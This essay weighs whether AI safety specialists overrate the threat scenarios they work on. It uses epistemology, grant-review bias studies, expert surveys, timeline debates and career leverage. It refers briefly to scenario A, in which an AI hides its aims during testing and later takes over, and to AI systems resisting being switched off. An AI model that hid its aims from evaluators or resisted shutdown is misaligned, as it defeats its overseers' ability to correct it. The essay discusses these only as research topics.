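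White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts from a case where the cause of a belief also supports it. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Training in interpretability may explain why someone believes in scenario A, but it gives the belief no comparable support.

According to Vavova, White thinks that Cohen's discovery is worrying only because it reveals disagreement. White imagines a case where Harvard has no graduate students but Cohen has good reason to believe that any who went there would reject the distinction. White says Cohen should still worry, because of the disagreement there would have been. If White is right, an interpretability researcher learns nothing from thinking about her training that she couldn't learn from knowing that able people in other fields put A at 10%.

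Vavova disagrees, and her view seems more useful for AI safety. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned about the brainwashing would have reason to doubt that opinion. Similarly, if nearly everyone in AI safety had a technical background, they might all overrate the dangers that technical people understand, with nobody in the field to object.

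### When to be less confident

Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to explain when such a discovery should lower someone's confidence. A woman watches a short video, reads some data about pet therapy for sick elderly patients and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that hidden cues in the video led half of the participants to read the data that way, and that they don't know which half she was in. She cannot reply, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe it does, so luckily I was in the other half," because that would use the belief as evidence for itself. Hidden cues might also have led the experimenters to misread the data, but they have no particular reason to think so, while there is a 50% chance that the cues in the video influenced her.

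Vavova draws from this the principle that a person who has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something must revise her confidence in it in proportion to that reason, as far as she can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led her to it.

Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at teaching philosophy, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If the question has a right answer, then at least one of these equally good schools has been leading its students to a wrong one. Cohen has no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should be less confident. Vavova then supposes that Cohen had reason to think that Quine, at Harvard, was very charismatic, that Ayer, at Oxford, was boring, and that students tend to follow charismatic teachers. In that case, he could reasonably think that the Harvard students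 were more likely to have gone wrong, and keep his view.

An interpretability researcher can likewise set aside A and her arguments for it, and ask whether training in interpretability makes people better at judging which AI catastrophe is most likely. If it helps about as much as any other relevant training, and specialists in the other fields mostly name their own scenarios, she is in Cohen's position. With five equally reliable fields, each naming its own scenario, the independent estimate for A is 20%, however good her arguments look to her. She could justify a higher estimate if people with her training had a better record of predicting developments across AI.

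Vavova does not say how far anyone should move, and 20% is probably too strict in practice. The philosophers had the same arguments. An interpretability researcher and a social scientist have usually heard the same main arguments too, but each has detailed knowledge the other lacks, and they may agree more once they have shared it. Cohen's problem applies to whatever disagreement remains.

### How a specialist might defend her belief

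She knows more about A than other people do, which is the obvious defence of her view, but most of what she knows is about how A would happen. To say that A is more likely than B, she also has to know about B. And if close study revealed how likely a scenario was, it should count against specialists' own scenarios as often as for them. Four of the five specialists study a scenario that isn't the most likely, and they should be the first to notice its weak points. Expertise could explain why one of them names her own scenario, but not why all five do. Lewis suggests some ways to tell insiders' knowledge from their bias, such as checking whether they foresee how wider opinion will change.

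Or she may cite self-selection, saying that she believed in A before she had any skill to protect. If so, her skill did not cause the belief, and she did nothing wrong at the time. But she now has a salary and a reputation, which can stop her from lowering her estimate even if they never raised it. If the evidence now supports 10% and she stays at 20% because of her job, she counts her fit twice, just like someone who moved up from 10% to 20% for the same reason. Her original belief may also have come from an accident, such as which book a friend lent her. Lewis imagines Oliver insisting that he committed himself to the opera only after an honest inquiry. Lewis thinks that many such claims, perhaps most, are mistaken, though it is hard to show which.

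She could also appeal to the view that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defends that view and argues that it removes some of the worry about schools and upbringing. The view is plausible for threat scenarios, where 10% and 20% for A might both be reasonable. But as Vavova points out, a person can still break her own standards. If the researcher would reject a weak argument for B but accepts an equally weak one for A, tolerance for other people's standards doesn't help her. According to Vavova, Schoenfield herself thinks that Cohen may have this sort of reason to worry.

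The most general objection is that this kind of doubt would undermine every belief, since everyone's opinions depend on where they grew up and what they happened to read. White raises a version of this worry about the demand that people prove their own reliability without relying on any of the reasoning in question. Vavova agrees that such a demand would lead to general scepticism, so her principle requires a researcher to revise her beliefs only if she has independent reason to think she is unreliable. The mere possibility that her training misled her is not enough, but she would have such a reason if she learned that specialists in four other fields, as able as she is, each favour the scenario they trained for. Even then, she would have to revise only her ranking of the scenarios and could go on trusting what she knows about neural networks.

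Many real cases will be less clear. A researcher may suspect that her training influenced her without knowing by how much, or whether the other fields are as reliable as hers. Yarandi (2023) calls cases like this "gray". Learning about the influence does not justify giving up the belief, but it gives the person a practical reason to address the worry. For the interpretability researcher, that could mean estimating A again from scratch, spending as much time on the arguments against it as on those in its favour. She may have less to fear from the answer than she thinks, because even if her estimate falls back to 10%, her best choice is C, where she can use most of what she already knows.

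## Evidence on whether researchers favour their own specialty

An example in which five specialists each name their own scenario is not evidence of how far real specialists favour theirs. In the notes to *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis suggests four ways to tell a biased insider from a well-informed one. He writes about supporters of the opera, but the same tests would work for specialists in a threat scenario.

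An investigator can compare groups with different earlier commitments. Lewis takes it as a sign of bias if people who already supported the opera are much more likely than others to call it best for human welfare. The investigator can also check whether insiders do better on related questions, such as predicting where expert opinion will move, or look at which way able people switch. If better thinkers tend to leave the opera for malaria charities, the remaining supporters' claim to special insight looks weak. Finally, she can compare people by which idea they met first. If those who started with the opera are more likely to defend it than those who first thought about human welfare, something besides the merits is influencing at least one of the groups.

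Lewis contrasts bias with expertise. The table adds self-selection and applies the tests to interpretability researchers who believe in scenario A (AI hides its aims, then takes over).

| Test | If their careers biased them | If they know more | If they believed in A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare them with other specialists | They rate A higher | They rate A higher, if A really is likely | They rate A higher, and did so before they trained |
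| Compare predictions on related matters | No better than others | Better than others | No better than others |
| Watch how able people move | They lower A once their careers no longer depend on it | Able outsiders raise A as they learn more | Believers enter the field, and few change their minds later |
| Compare people who met A and B in different orders | Whichever came first does better | No difference once people know both well | No difference, if chance set the order |

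Comparing groups is the easiest of the four tests, but on its own it does almost nothing to distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same gap. It helps only if someone asked the researchers for their views before they trained. The order test has a similar weakness, since a student who already fears A will probably read about A first. Predictions are more informative, but an interpretability researcher could be very good at predicting whether the next model will hide its aims in a test and no better than anyone else at judging whether A is the most likely catastrophe. She could also be both better informed and biased. Detecting that requires measuring expertise and bias separately, as an economist did for medical research.

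### Grant reviewers in medicine

Committees of working scientists score grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Some applications are close to a reviewer's own work. In a guide for applicants, one reviewer described the attitude of a panel member who specialises in neurotoxicology: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

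Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, analysed 93,558 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants with and without a close reviewer would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent rather than temporary committee members. Permanent members have more influence, partly because each typically gives the first assessment of eight to ten applications, against one or two for a temporary member. The applicants being compared had very similar records, so a difference in their success probably came from the reviewers' influence.

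Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including those the NIH rejected. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and they publish it even if they get no money. Li matched each application to articles on the same topic that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, then counted how often other scientists cited those articles.

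With a measure of quality, bias and expertise leave different traces. In simplified form,

chance of funding = a + b × quality

Bias towards nearby work raises a, which helps every nearby application regardless of quality, while expertise raises b, which helps the good ones and hurts the weak ones.

Li found that each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, equivalent to the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. But when a permanent member knew the area, the committee's decision also responded over 50% more strongly to quality.

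Li then estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, about 2,500 decisions would have changed and NIH-funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%.

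Li argues against the possibility that the reviewers were unbiased and saw value in nearby work that citations miss. In that case, their decisions would have followed citations less closely for nearby work, but they followed them more closely. This is a good argument, but citations are not a fully independent standard, because many come from scientists in the same specialty, who may share the reviewers' enthusiasms.

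Committees also varied widely around this average. In the worst quarter to a third of them, better applications were less likely to get funding. Li suggests that some of these committees may have had goals that lead to fewer citations, such as giving new investigators a chance.

### Evaluators who were harder on nearby work

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied the "intellectual distance" between a research proposal and an evaluator's expertise. They found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) mentions experimental evidence of this pattern from a blinded review that measured expertise directly.

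This result and Li's can both be true, though they seem to be opposites. As an invented example, suppose proposals range in quality from −2 (very weak) to +2 (excellent). An outsider scores each one as 5 + 0.5 × quality, and a specialist scores it as 5.2 + 0.8 × quality. The extra 0.2 represents the specialist's bias in favour of her own area, and the steeper slope represents her expertise.

A good proposal (quality +1) gets 5.5 from the outsider and 6.0 from the specialist. A weak one (quality −1) gets 4.5 from the outsider and 4.4 from the specialist. If nine out of ten proposals are weak and the tenth is good, the specialist's average is slightly lower than the outsider's (4.56 against 4.60), so she looks harsh even though she is biased in the proposals' favour. Li's data fit this pattern, since close reviewers did not help every applicant and weaker nearby proposals received lower scores.

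The two studies also measured closeness differently. Li counted applicants as close if the reviewer had cited their work. Scientists usually cite work they find useful, so these applicants were largely people whose work the reviewer already valued. The other study measured shared expertise, which also includes rivals and people whose methods the reviewer thinks are wrong.

Blinding may matter too, because reviewers who don't know whose proposal they are reading have less opportunity to favour a person or a laboratory. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and have to score the investigator as well as the idea. The amount at stake may also have differed. At the NIH, closeness affected whether applicants got funding more than it affected their scores, which Li interprets as a sign that reviewers act on a bias mostly when it could change the outcome.

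Neither result transfers easily to threat scenarios. Grant reviewers compare projects, and NIH committees mostly compare projects within one theme, such as cellular signalling. An interpretability researcher could judge other people's interpretability proposals harshly and still overrate the danger they all address. Biomedical reviewers have also seen which earlier projects worked, but nobody has seen which AI catastrophe happens. AI safety specialists may therefore have a similar bias with less expertise to offset it, at least when they judge how likely a scenario is. Li's work is a reason to ask people who know the area, and accept some bias, when judging which project best addresses a given scenario.

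### Surveys of AI researchers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed specialists about their own areas from December 2024 to March 2025. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (*Expert Survey*, 2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, starting with those who were first author on important papers in each area, and 53 answered. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5.

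Respondents rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Importance defined this way depends on both how likely a danger is and how much a solution would help, so a high rating for interpretability is not enough to infer the respondent's probability for A.

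Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a rating of 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this broad optimism a strong signal for funders. But the respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each. Suppose each area had only a 30% chance of being rated that highly (an invented figure). Someone who rated ten areas would then have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of rating at least one that highly. So the result would not be surprising even if most respondents thought poorly of most areas.

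Bias, better information and self-selection would each lead respondents to rate their own research areas highly. Well-informed respondents would know of opportunities that others miss, and self-selected ones would have entered an area because they thought it important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether experts favoured their own areas.

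Even without anonymity, a survey in which people rate only their own areas lacks the necessary comparison. Suppose three groups of specialists each estimated the probability of all three scenarios and gave these invented answers:

| Specialists in | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Each group puts its own scenario 20 percentage points higher than the other two groups do. A survey that asked people only about their own scenario would collect just 40%, 50% and 50%, which are not enough to calculate that difference.

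O'Brien and colleagues had a sensible reason for asking people to rate only areas within their own expertise. Any bias should then be more uniform across areas and distort the ranking less. In the example, taking 20 points off each group's estimate of its own scenario still leaves B and C level, with A behind them. But this works only if all specialists exaggerate by about the same amount, and it doesn't correct for bias in claims about absolute levels, such as the finding about 52 of the 53. The ranking also rests on very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the top area, forecasting what new capabilities will emerge as models grow.

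Field (2025) surveyed 111 people inside and outside AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% (about ten people) were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Respondents rated their agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57.

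Lewis's comparison between groups shows a large gap, but not which side is biased. A safety researcher's job seems more worthwhile if the risks are high, and an engineer at an AI company has reasons to hope that they are low.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks (correlation −0.23). Field also asked about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

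Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from real disagreement with it. That is possible, since someone who learns why a capable system might resist being switched off could reasonably become more worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that literature than people who think the subject is silly. Joining a group of worried colleagues may also teach a person the vocabulary and make them more worried. The correlation is weak, too, at 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

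The more concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue the reverse, that their fear comes from not understanding how today's systems work. Each group knew more about the material its own view makes relevant, as one would expect whichever view is correct.

One part of the survey was an experiment that could have shown whether reading causes experts to change their opinions. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people got as far as the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and each read for less than five minutes.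 The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reading doesn't change experts' minds, and almost no evidence about how years of specialisation affect their views.

The survey also did not record how likely people thought different scenarios were. When asked about the top misconception, one respondent named the belief that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI and not from slow, accumulating harms to society. That person apparently takes slow harms more seriously than rogue AI, but would look like a sceptic to anyone who measured concern about AI by concern about rogue AI.

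### A study that could separate the explanations

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists in several dangers, including AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, for forecasts across them. An investigator can use data like this to compare how nuclear specialists and AI specialists rate the risks from nuclear war and from AI. If each group rated its own danger higher than the other group did, superior knowledge would not easily explain the whole pattern. But treating AI as one danger puts specialists in different AI scenarios in the same group, so this comparison cannot show whether any of them overrates their own scenario.

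A survey could test whether AI safety researchers favour their own specialty by recording each person's specialty and asking everyone for the probabilities of A, B, C and "something else". The questions would not be hard to write, since the poll described in the opening section already covered five named scenarios. The survey would measure how far specialists lean towards their own scenario, which an outsider needs to know to discount their claims, but it would not explain why they lean that way.

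To tell whether researchers choose a specialty because of their views or change their views after joining it, someone would have to survey them before they specialise. Several training programmes could ask applicants how probable they think each threat scenario is. If applicants for interpretability already rate scenario A as more probable than applicants for policy work do, that difference comes from self-selection. The programmes could then use a lottery to assign applicants who would be happy with any of several projects, and ask them again a year or two later. Any gap that opens up between the groups assigned by lottery must come from the training and the work that followed.

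Such a study might need about 260 students, half trained in interpretability and half in something else. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7 percentage points, which is about how far apart the debaters in the earlier experiments moved on the facts. This assumes that students' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess. If their first answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, about 130 students in total would be enough.

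Training could change the students' views by teaching them something, so the study would also need to test their expertise. The students could forecast whether certain events will happen within the year, such as an AI company reporting that a model hid its aims during testing. If the interpretability group forecasts these better than the other groups, it has learned something relevant, and the investigators can measure its expertise separately from its lean towards A, much as Li did.

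They could also compare the direction in which each group's estimates change. An unbiased student can't expect training to raise her estimate of A from 20% to 27%, because if she did, her estimate should already be 27%. Training might still happen to turn up good evidence for A. But if students of A, B and C each raised their estimate of the scenario they studied, learning would be a poor explanation.

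That pattern still wouldn't prove that motives were responsible, since a student might find the scenario she knows best easiest to imagine. To test for a motive, the programmes could give half of each group a grant restricted to their current subject and the other half a grant of equal size that they can spend on any subject. Both halves would get the same training, but those with unrestricted grants would lose less if their scenario turned out to be unlikely. If they also favoured it less, the most natural explanation would be that what people stand to lose affects what they believe.

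## Leaving one's strengths to follow a leverage argument

A social scientist studies why governments depend on their citizens, which makes him useful against scenario B. At a conference he hears that transformative AI may be two or three years away, that hardly anyone is ready for it, and that anyone who cares about the outcome should work on preventing an AI takeover now. This is a leverage argument, a case for working on a scenario because effort counts for more there, even if another scenario is more likely. He still doesn't think takeover is the most likely danger, but he drops his research and starts learning to program neural networks.

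Whether it is a mistake for a researcher to leave the work they are good at to follow a leverage argument depends on the researcher as well as the argument. The best-known leverage argument is about timelines, and much of it is sound.

### The case for short timelines

If transformative AI arrives within a few years, few people will have had time to prepare for it, so each person who did will make a larger difference. As a simple model, suppose progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each new researcher adds less than the one before. A newcomer then adds about five times as much to a field of 300 people as to a field of 1,500.

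There is also a reason to work on early dates first. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty, and the same 500 people are available throughout. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. To give both dates equal working hours, they have to spend the entire first decade on the earlier one. But this holds only for work that can wait, and training a generation of researchers can't be left to the last six months.

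Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2026 reply to an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord that most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should focus on short timelines. He considers short timelines neglected, and easier to plan for because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. He also considers them riskier, and he expects most kinds of work to achieve more where the risk is higher. Finally, he thinks people reason better about a situation that is close and concrete.

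He also thinks short timelines are fairly likely, giving a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Finally, he expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI comes later, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. If he is right, preparing for too early a date wastes little work. He admits that there is no consensus and that the arguments are not clear-cut.

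### Ord's broad timelines

Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the essay to which Greenblatt was replying, that people should have a wide range of dates rather than short or long timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree are closer to the truth. Even forecasters known for short timelines have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is from 3 to 100 years.

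Ord accepts part of the leverage argument. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early AI, preparing for it more than its probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early AI, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know how the whole field divides its effort. If so, they are probably undervaluing work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

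He gives the example of writing another book, which he used to think there was no time for because a book takes about five years to have a real effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be her best option about half the time after she takes AI timelines into account.

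Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than their advice suggests. Greenblatt agrees with what he takes to be Ord's main claim, that people should plan for a wide range of dates. They differ on probability. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years, well above Ord's 20%, although that automation might come some time before the upheaval Ord is dating. They also differ on how well work keeps its value. Ord points out that the leading companies, techniques and political order may all be different by 2035, and he is less keen on plans that depend on details of today's world. An audit method that works only on current models would be an example.

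The leverage argument also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, so two people with the same timelines can reach opposite conclusions about which worlds to focus on. Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely may find most of the danger in worlds where AI arrives unusually early, which is a reason to focus on those. A person who thinks catastrophe very likely might instead look for worlds where survival is still possible, and AI may come late in those.

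Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is about three years away for Greenblatt and seven for Ord, based on a rough interpolation between the figures they give. A doctoral student could finish in seven years but not in three.

### What the future is worth if takeover is avoided

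Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future would go badly anyway, so a riskier world is not always a better place to work. In Forethought's note on leverage, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill try to estimate how much this matters. They considered full automation of AI research at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimated the chance of avoiding each of four ways the future could go wrong without an AI takeover. Each estimate assumes that the world has avoided the problems above it in the table.

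| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
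| Value of the future (product) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. The main drawback of early AI is a higher risk that a few people seize power, while that of late AI is that authoritarian countries probably have more influence. A researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. This comparison leaves aside how likely each date is.

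These figures are very uncertain. The two authors' totals for 2027 differ by a factor of about five, mainly because they disagree about what counts as good enough values. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Taylor calls several of her inputs "illegible guesses", and both authors say they could easily have ranked short timelines first on another day. They consider the conceptual point more important than the numbers, and it does show that neglect and high risk alone don't settle which timelines have the most leverage.

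Forethought's advice also varies with the kind of contribution. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well do best to focus on short timelines, because money can't replace them if there is no time to train anyone else. Funders should probably aim closer to 2035, which leaves time to build organisations that can use large sums well. People trying to improve the future after takeover is avoided, for instance by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on long timelines, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in those.

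Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to the counterargument based on this last group. If much of the field's work should go into improving the future after takeover is avoided, and if that work has more leverage when AI comes late, the case for short timelines is weaker. He currently accepts neither premise but is very unsure about both. The social scientist's research on B probably belongs in this group, so the general argument for short timelines may not have covered work like his.

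### Where the multipliers come from

Some writers express the leverage argument as a multiplier, a number for how much more effort counts in one period than in another. One blogger applied such numbers to a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 taking a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036, but not after that. The blogger weighted the periods using estimates that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, with 15% of the important decisions about AI falling before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later.

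On these figures, the student should take the degree. She gives up 15 points of importance while she studies and gains 40% of 45, which is 18. But the blogger multiplies the value of work by three for worlds where the important decisions come before 2029, and by one third for worlds where they come after 2036. With these weights, she gives up 45 points to gain 18, so she should start work at once.

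The recommendation depends on whether the first multiplier is above 1.2, since 15 × 1.2 = 18, and nobody has measured that multiplier. The one third makes no difference here because the degree has no effect after 2036. The blogger says that the numbers may be totally wrong. They are crudely adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, so nobody should choose a career based on these guesses.

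The example also assumes that the student is as effective in her first two years of work as she would be later without the degree. If she achieved only 40% as much in those years, starting at once would gain her 0.4 × 45 = 18 points, and the two options would tie. A new graduate in a junior policy job might well achieve less than 40%, and then the degree would be the better choice even if the multiplier of three is right.

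A similar calculation shows how much depends on the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt. Take a project that has no effect for five years, such as a book, and compare it with work that helps immediately and stays just as useful later. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before the project pays off, and m the multiplier for work in that case. To match the quick work, the slow project has to be better by a factor of

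(p × m + 1 − p) / (1 − p)

With no multiplier (m = 1), this comes to 1.25 on Ord's probability of 20% and 2 on Greenblatt's 50%. With a multiplier of three, it rises to 1.75 for Ord and 4 for Greenblatt. A person's abilities can easily differ by more than that. In the invented table from the opening section, the social scientist's fit is 1.6 for B and 0.2 for A, a ratio of eight.

### Whose leverage it is

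Writers who address a whole field can estimate how likely a scenario is and how much a typical competent worker could do about it, but they can't know how good each reader would be at the work. A leverage argument therefore usually describes what a typical worker could do. Readers who treat it as an estimate of their own leverage make a mistake, because it leaves out their personal fit.

For the social scientist, the table makes the cost easy to see.

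| What he takes into account | Scenario he chooses | What he achieves |
|---|---|---|
| General opportunity | A | 0.06 |
| Probability × general opportunity | C | 0.40 |
| Probability × general opportunity × fit | B | 0.80 |

If he looks only for the scenario where effort matters most, he chooses A and loses more than nine tenths of what he could have achieved. If he also considers probability, he chooses C and still loses half. For A to be his best choice, its general opportunity would have to be 40 instead of 3, so a multiplier of three, even if it were correct, would be far too small.

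The interpretability researcher loses much less by ignoring her fit. If she considered only general opportunity, she would choose A and achieve 0.45 instead of 0.60. If she also considered probability, she would choose C, her best option. A leverage argument can therefore be good advice for one person and terrible advice for another, even when both understand it and agree about the facts.

Delaney argues that people should specialise in different timelines even if they assign the same probabilities to them. Staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts should pay more attention to very short timelines, and high-school students to longer ones. A high-school student who thinks AI will probably arrive within three years may still do the most good by preparing for longer timelines, because she can do so little if it arrives that soon.

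The social scientist might say that his fit for A will improve with training. It may, but training takes time, and he is moving to A because he thinks there isn't much. If he needs three years to become a competent programmer and AI is two years away, the argument that persuaded him to retrain also makes the retraining pointless. (How much people actually lose by changing fields is a separate question, on which other sciences have evidence.)

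He could do better by looking for work on A that uses his existing skills, such as studying how governments would react to signs of a takeover. If this raised his fit for A from 0.2 to 0.8, the value would be 0.24, four times what he would achieve as a beginner in programming but still well below his 0.80 on B. People can respond to a leverage argument without giving up what they are good at, and it is usually worth checking for such a role first.

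### When the mistake is motivated

The social scientist may simply have forgotten about fit. He heard a speaker talk about leverage and didn't notice that the speaker meant leverage for a typical worker. In that case, he would change his plans if someone showed him the table, and his mistake would not be motivated reasoning, since no wish led him to the conclusion.

A researcher who gives up his main advantage may also gain something from the move, so such a wish may still be influencing him. This error may attract less suspicion than believing in the scenario that suits one's skills. People expect self-interested reasoning to leave someone where he started, and giving something up looks sincere, both to onlookers and to the person doing it.

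A researcher who leaves his strengths to follow a leverage argument may gain status. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that prestige evolved because people defer to those who seem skilled or successful and in return get to learn from them. Since it is often hard to tell which of a successful person's habits made him successful, learners copy many of them. They also judge who is worth copying partly by whom other people defer to. This would usually be a sensible way to learn a craft, but someone who copies a successful researcher's choice of threat scenario may be copying something that had little to do with that researcher's success.

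When an eminent researcher works on A, his choice reflects his own fit as well as the probability and general opportunity of A. A newcomer who copies the choice is relying on his fit, which she doesn't have. She could reasonably adopt his estimates of probability and general opportunity, since he may know far more about them than she does, but he is no authority on her fit, at least until he has seen her work.

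Doubt about one's own judgment can have a similar effect. If the social scientist stays with B and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is his alone, whereas if he follows a famous argument, he will at least share the mistake with respected people. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists, among common mistakes, choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. Many people would find it more painful to imagine still writing a book when AI takes over than to imagine having worked badly on the urgent problem, even if the book had the higher expected value.

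Urgency is attractive for other reasons too. Work on a danger that may arrive in two years can feel more important than work on one that may arrive in fifteen, and it gives people a reason to stop comparing options and get started. Greenblatt counts some of this as an advantage, since people think more clearly about near things. He could be right about people already well placed, but someone who feels she has no time to think is unlikely to estimate her fit for the work carefully.

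Many people can also come to work on the same scenario without any of these motives. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who observe one another can end up ignoring their own information, and named this an informational cascade.

Suppose researchers choose one after another between two scenarios, A and C, one of which is the better choice for all of them. Each has private evidence that points to the better one two times out of three. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not why, and if the evidence on each side is equal, they follow their own. The first two researchers each have evidence for A and choose it. The third has evidence for C, but she can infer that the first two had evidence for A, so she counts two pieces for A and one for C and rationally chooses A. The fourth learns nothing from her choice, because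 she would have chosen A whatever her evidence was. He and everyone after him therefore face the same evidence from earlier choices as she did, and also choose A whatever their own evidence is.

If a hundred people do this, they all seem to have judged A to be better, but their choices reflect only two people's evidence. The crowd has a 20% chance of settling on the wrong scenario, compared with 33% for each person deciding alone, so each person does better by following. But if all hundred had revealed their private evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. And if their fits differ, as they do in reality, no single scenario is the right choice for all of them.

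Something like this can happen with forecasts. The blogger with the master's example broadly defers to Greenblatt on timelines and also took the importance of each period from him, so a newcomer who reads both is reading one person's forecast twice. Greenblatt knows of this risk and usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, though he admits the two are hard to separate. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* mentions information cascades as one reason for reluctance to publish probabilities at all.

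The evidence that such motives matter in AI safety is mostly personal testimony. A Finnish data scientist who helped organise a local effective altruism group described why she would have liked to be convinced that AI was an extreme danger. Many of the writers who had influenced her thought AI safety was crucially important, people she admired worked on it, there was funding, and her skills were in demand. She thought she would be happier if she could press a button and believe in the danger. She noticed that in discussions she spoke as a different version of herself, one who said "we" should work on AI safety. Eventually she asked her friends whether they would still be friends with her if she decided that AI safety wasn't important, and they said yes.

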